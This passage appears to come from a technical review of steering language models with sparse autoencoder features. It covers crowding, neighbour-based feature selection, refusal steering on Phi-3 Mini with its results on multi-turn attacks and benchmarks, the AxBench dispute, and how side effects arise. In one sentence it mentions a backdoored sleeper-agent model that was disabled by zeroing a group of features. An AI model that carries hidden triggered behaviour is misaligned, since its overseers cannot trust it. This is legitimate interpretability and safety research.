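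The failure on Qwen is harder to explain. Crowding was not predictive among the features that worked, and including the 15 features that never reached the threshold made the correlation positive (0.275). Crowded features in Qwen were more likely to fail, the opposite of the pattern in Gemma.

Even where crowding helps predict the minimum dose, it ranks features only roughly. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 of the 88 working features had a minimum dose of 2, 3 or 5. Regressions on crowding and two related measures explained at most 7% of the variation in dose.

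A likely reason that steering has a stronger effect on features with many close neighbours in the SAE's dictionary is that SAEs place many features along directions where the model makes fine distinctions, and later layers respond strongly to those directions. Khan and colleagues suggest instead that steering such a feature activates its neighbours, which push the model in the same direction. But the model never uses the SAE's features, so more neighbours in the dictionary cannot make the added vector stronger.

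The neighbours of easily steered features pointed more towards refusal than the neighbours of hard-to-steer features, with average cosines of 0.129 and 0.038. However, the refusal direction in this test was the average of the selected features' directions, so a feature near the middle of that group would automatically score well. Measuring the refusal direction independently would show whether crowding predicts anything beyond a feature's own alignment with refusal.

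Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so it is unclear whether crowded features are better or worse overall. Suppose a crowded feature needs 2 units of steering to change the target behaviour and disturbs 15 later features per unit, while an isolated one needs 5 units and disturbs 10 per unit. If the disturbance grows in proportion to the dose, the crowded feature disturbs 30 later features and the isolated one disturbs 50. Comparisons should therefore use doses that change the target behaviour equally, rather than equal doses.

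### Steering with similar features together

Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, deliberately used neighbouring features to steer. They built on methods that steer with a large set of features. These methods rank features by how differently they activate on examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour, then combine the decoder directions of the top k features.

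SAEs often split one concept among several features, and some of these can rank low even though they would help with steering. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the selection:

1. Start with the highest-ranked features, called the core.
2. For each core feature, add those with the most similar decoder directions from a larger pool of candidates.
3. Stop when the set contains k features.
4. Reduce the weight of each added feature according to its similarity to the core.

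On Llama 2 7B, this raised the success rate at avoiding toxic text from 80.8% to 85.3% for one ranking method. Most gains were smaller. On Gemma 3 12B, 11 of 12 comparisons improved, usually by about a percentage point.

To test whether similarity mattered, Liu and colleagues replaced the neighbours with random features from the same pool. On Gemma 2 2B, the sets with neighbours scored two to six percentage points higher than the random ones, but only one to two points higher than ordinary top-k selection. The ordinary methods scored up to six points lower in this test than in the main results for the same model and task, which Liu and colleagues don't explain.

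The length of the steering vector could account for some of the advantage. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.5 add up to a vector of length 1.73, compared with 1.41 if they are perpendicular. Unless the sums are rescaled to the same length, adding similar features together changes the model's activations more than adding random ones at the same steering strength.

The cosine similarity between two features' directions didn't always reflect how related their descriptions were. The closest neighbour of a feature for medical test results was one for punctuation, with a cosine of 0.44, while a feature for anger had a cosine of only 0.20 with one for profanity.

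These results are still evidence against assuming that a single feature controls a whole concept. If a concept is split among several features, each controls only part of it, and the SAE's size partly determines how many features share it. Bricken and colleagues' sleeper agent is consistent with this, since its behaviour stopped only when they zeroed a group of similar features. A more direct test would compare a single feature with that feature plus its neighbours, which Liu and colleagues did not do.

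### Safer answers but lower scores

An early experiment showed that the side effects of steering can matter a lot. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) steered Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to refuse harmful requests more often. They looked for features that were active while the model refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail, tested which ones increased refusals on other harmful prompts, and clamped the most effective one to 10 or 12.

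The first three columns show refusals of unsafe prompts, the success rate of attacks spread over several turns, and refusals of safe prompts. MMLU tests general knowledge, and GSM8K tests school maths.

| Method | Unsafe refused | Attacks succeeding | Safe refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
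| Feature clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Clamping made the model more robust, but the higher clamp value cut its maths score by more than half. The model didn't refuse any benchmark questions, so the score must have dropped because its answers got worse. Written safety instructions stopped slightly more multi-turn attacks than the higher clamp value did and barely affected the benchmark scores, but the model refused fewer single unsafe prompts with them.

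O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so poor reconstruction does not explain the drop in maths scores. But adding a vector of the same length in any direction might have caused a similar drop. Without a random vector of that length as a control, the result is weak evidence that refusal and maths are specifically connected.

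### Why *AxBench* and its reply disagree

*AxBench* compares SAE steering with other ways of making a model include a concept in its answers. It tests 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taking the concepts from existing descriptions of SAE features. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

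3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

which is zero if any rating is zero. Prompting came first, followed by fine-tuning. SAEs did worse than simple steering vectors made from contrasting examples.

The reply, *Steering LLMs?* by Jørgensen and Hansen, gives examples of the scoring. With an alcohol feature active, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then added a warning about drinking, which scored 1.5. With a China feature active, it answered a question about Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing, which got full marks for the concept but zero overall.

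Jørgensen and Hansen argue that SAEs can do much better than *AxBench* reports. Their experiments differed in several ways:

| | *AxBench* | *Steering LLMs?* |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | A language model's descriptions of features | Tags that users gave to Stack Exchange posts |
| Choice of features | A sample of described features | Up to 50 best matches between features and tags per forum |
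| Check that features affect the output | No | Yes |
| SAEs | More active features per token | About 10 active features per token |
| Steering strength | One for all features, according to the reply | One for each feature |

The last difference may not be real, because *AxBench* appears to describe choosing a strength for each concept.

With the new selection, SAE steering on Gemma 2 9B came close to the score *AxBench* reports for LoRA fine-tuning, but stayed below prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen tuned their method at layer 32, and it also worked at the held-out layer 17. The method did not work well on Llama 3.1 8B.

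The choice of features seems to explain much of the improvement. Selected features steered better than random ones even with their old descriptions. Using less sparse SAEs made little difference, as did leaving out the check on the output. When Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their old descriptions, the results largely agreed with *AxBench*.

Both findings can be true, because a randomly chosen feature usually steers poorly while a carefully chosen one can steer well. But someone who needs to control a particular concept can't always pick from the best 50, because the dictionary may have no good feature for that concept.

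The comparison with LoRA is also uneven because the LoRA score came from the original concepts, not the Stack Exchange tags. The tags were probably easier, since prompting scored higher on them than on the original descriptions. Training LoRA on the same tags would show whether SAEs match it.

### Clear features are not always useful ones

Choosing features would be easier if the ones that are easiest to understand were also the best for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested this by comparing whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, covering five SAE types and six levels of sparsity. For each one, they measured how well a language model could predict when the SAE's features fire and how well those features steered on *AxBench*.

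The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall correlation of 0.298, so in about 65% of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one also steered better. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs, at 0.543, and absent for those with more than 500 active features per token. These comparisons use each SAE's average scores, so they don't show whether the most interpretable features within one SAE steer best.

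Wang and colleagues also selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised the average steering score in Gemma 2 2B from 0.133 to 0.328, compared with 0.233 for an existing selection method. The improvement is large, but 0.328 is still low on a scale that goes up to 2. Wang and colleagues picked the best subset of features for each SAE by its steering performance, which may have inflated the result.

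They conclude that the link with interpretability disappears among the most useful features. But they base this on a correlation of −0.069 between interpretability and the percentage improvement from selection. An SAE that already steers well has less room for a large percentage improvement, so interpretability could still predict the final score, which is what matters to someone choosing an SAE.

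### Three causes of side effects

Side effects can come from a badly chosen feature, from overlapping directions or from the model's later computation. Suppose later layers detect refusal along a unit vector r and use another unit vector m for arithmetic, and making the model refuse requires adding 10 units along r.

A badly chosen feature might have a cosine of only 0.2 with r. Moving 10 units along r would then take 50 units of the feature, which would also push the activation 49 units at right angles to r. With a cosine of 0.8, it would take only 12.5 units, with 7.5 at right angles. Choosing a better feature therefore greatly reduces the side effects. The gains from feature selection in *Steering LLMs?* suggest that badly chosen features are common.

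Directions can also overlap. If r and m have a cosine of 0.3, steering 10 units along r also adds 3 units along m, even if the feature matches r perfectly. Removing the component along m from the steering vector prevents this and requires only a slightly larger push, since 10.5 units along the remaining direction still provide 10 along r.

Finally, later layers can cause side effects even if r and m are perpendicular. They might suppress detailed answers in response to a refusal signal. They also rescale their input, so adding a perpendicular vector as long as the original activation shrinks the original content to 71% of its previous size. Choosing a different feature or removing an overlap would not prevent either effect.

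The overlap between two fixed directions is the same on every passage, so it can't by itself explain why a feature's effect changes with the text. Later computation must therefore contribute to the low stability in Gemma and Llama, unless it is mostly numerical error.

Four further runs on Phi-3 Mini could help explain its lower maths scores:

1. Steer with each of the other four features that O'Brien and colleagues found to affect refusal, at doses that produce the same refusal rate. If maths scores differ widely, the choice of feature matters.
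2. Find the directions that the model uses for maths, remove them from the steering vector and restore the original refusal rate. If maths recovers, overlap was responsible.
3. Add a random vector of the same length. If maths falls just as far, the size of the push is enough to explain the loss.
4. Steer as before, but reset selected later activations to their unsteered values. If maths recovers while refusals continue, those activations carry the side effect.
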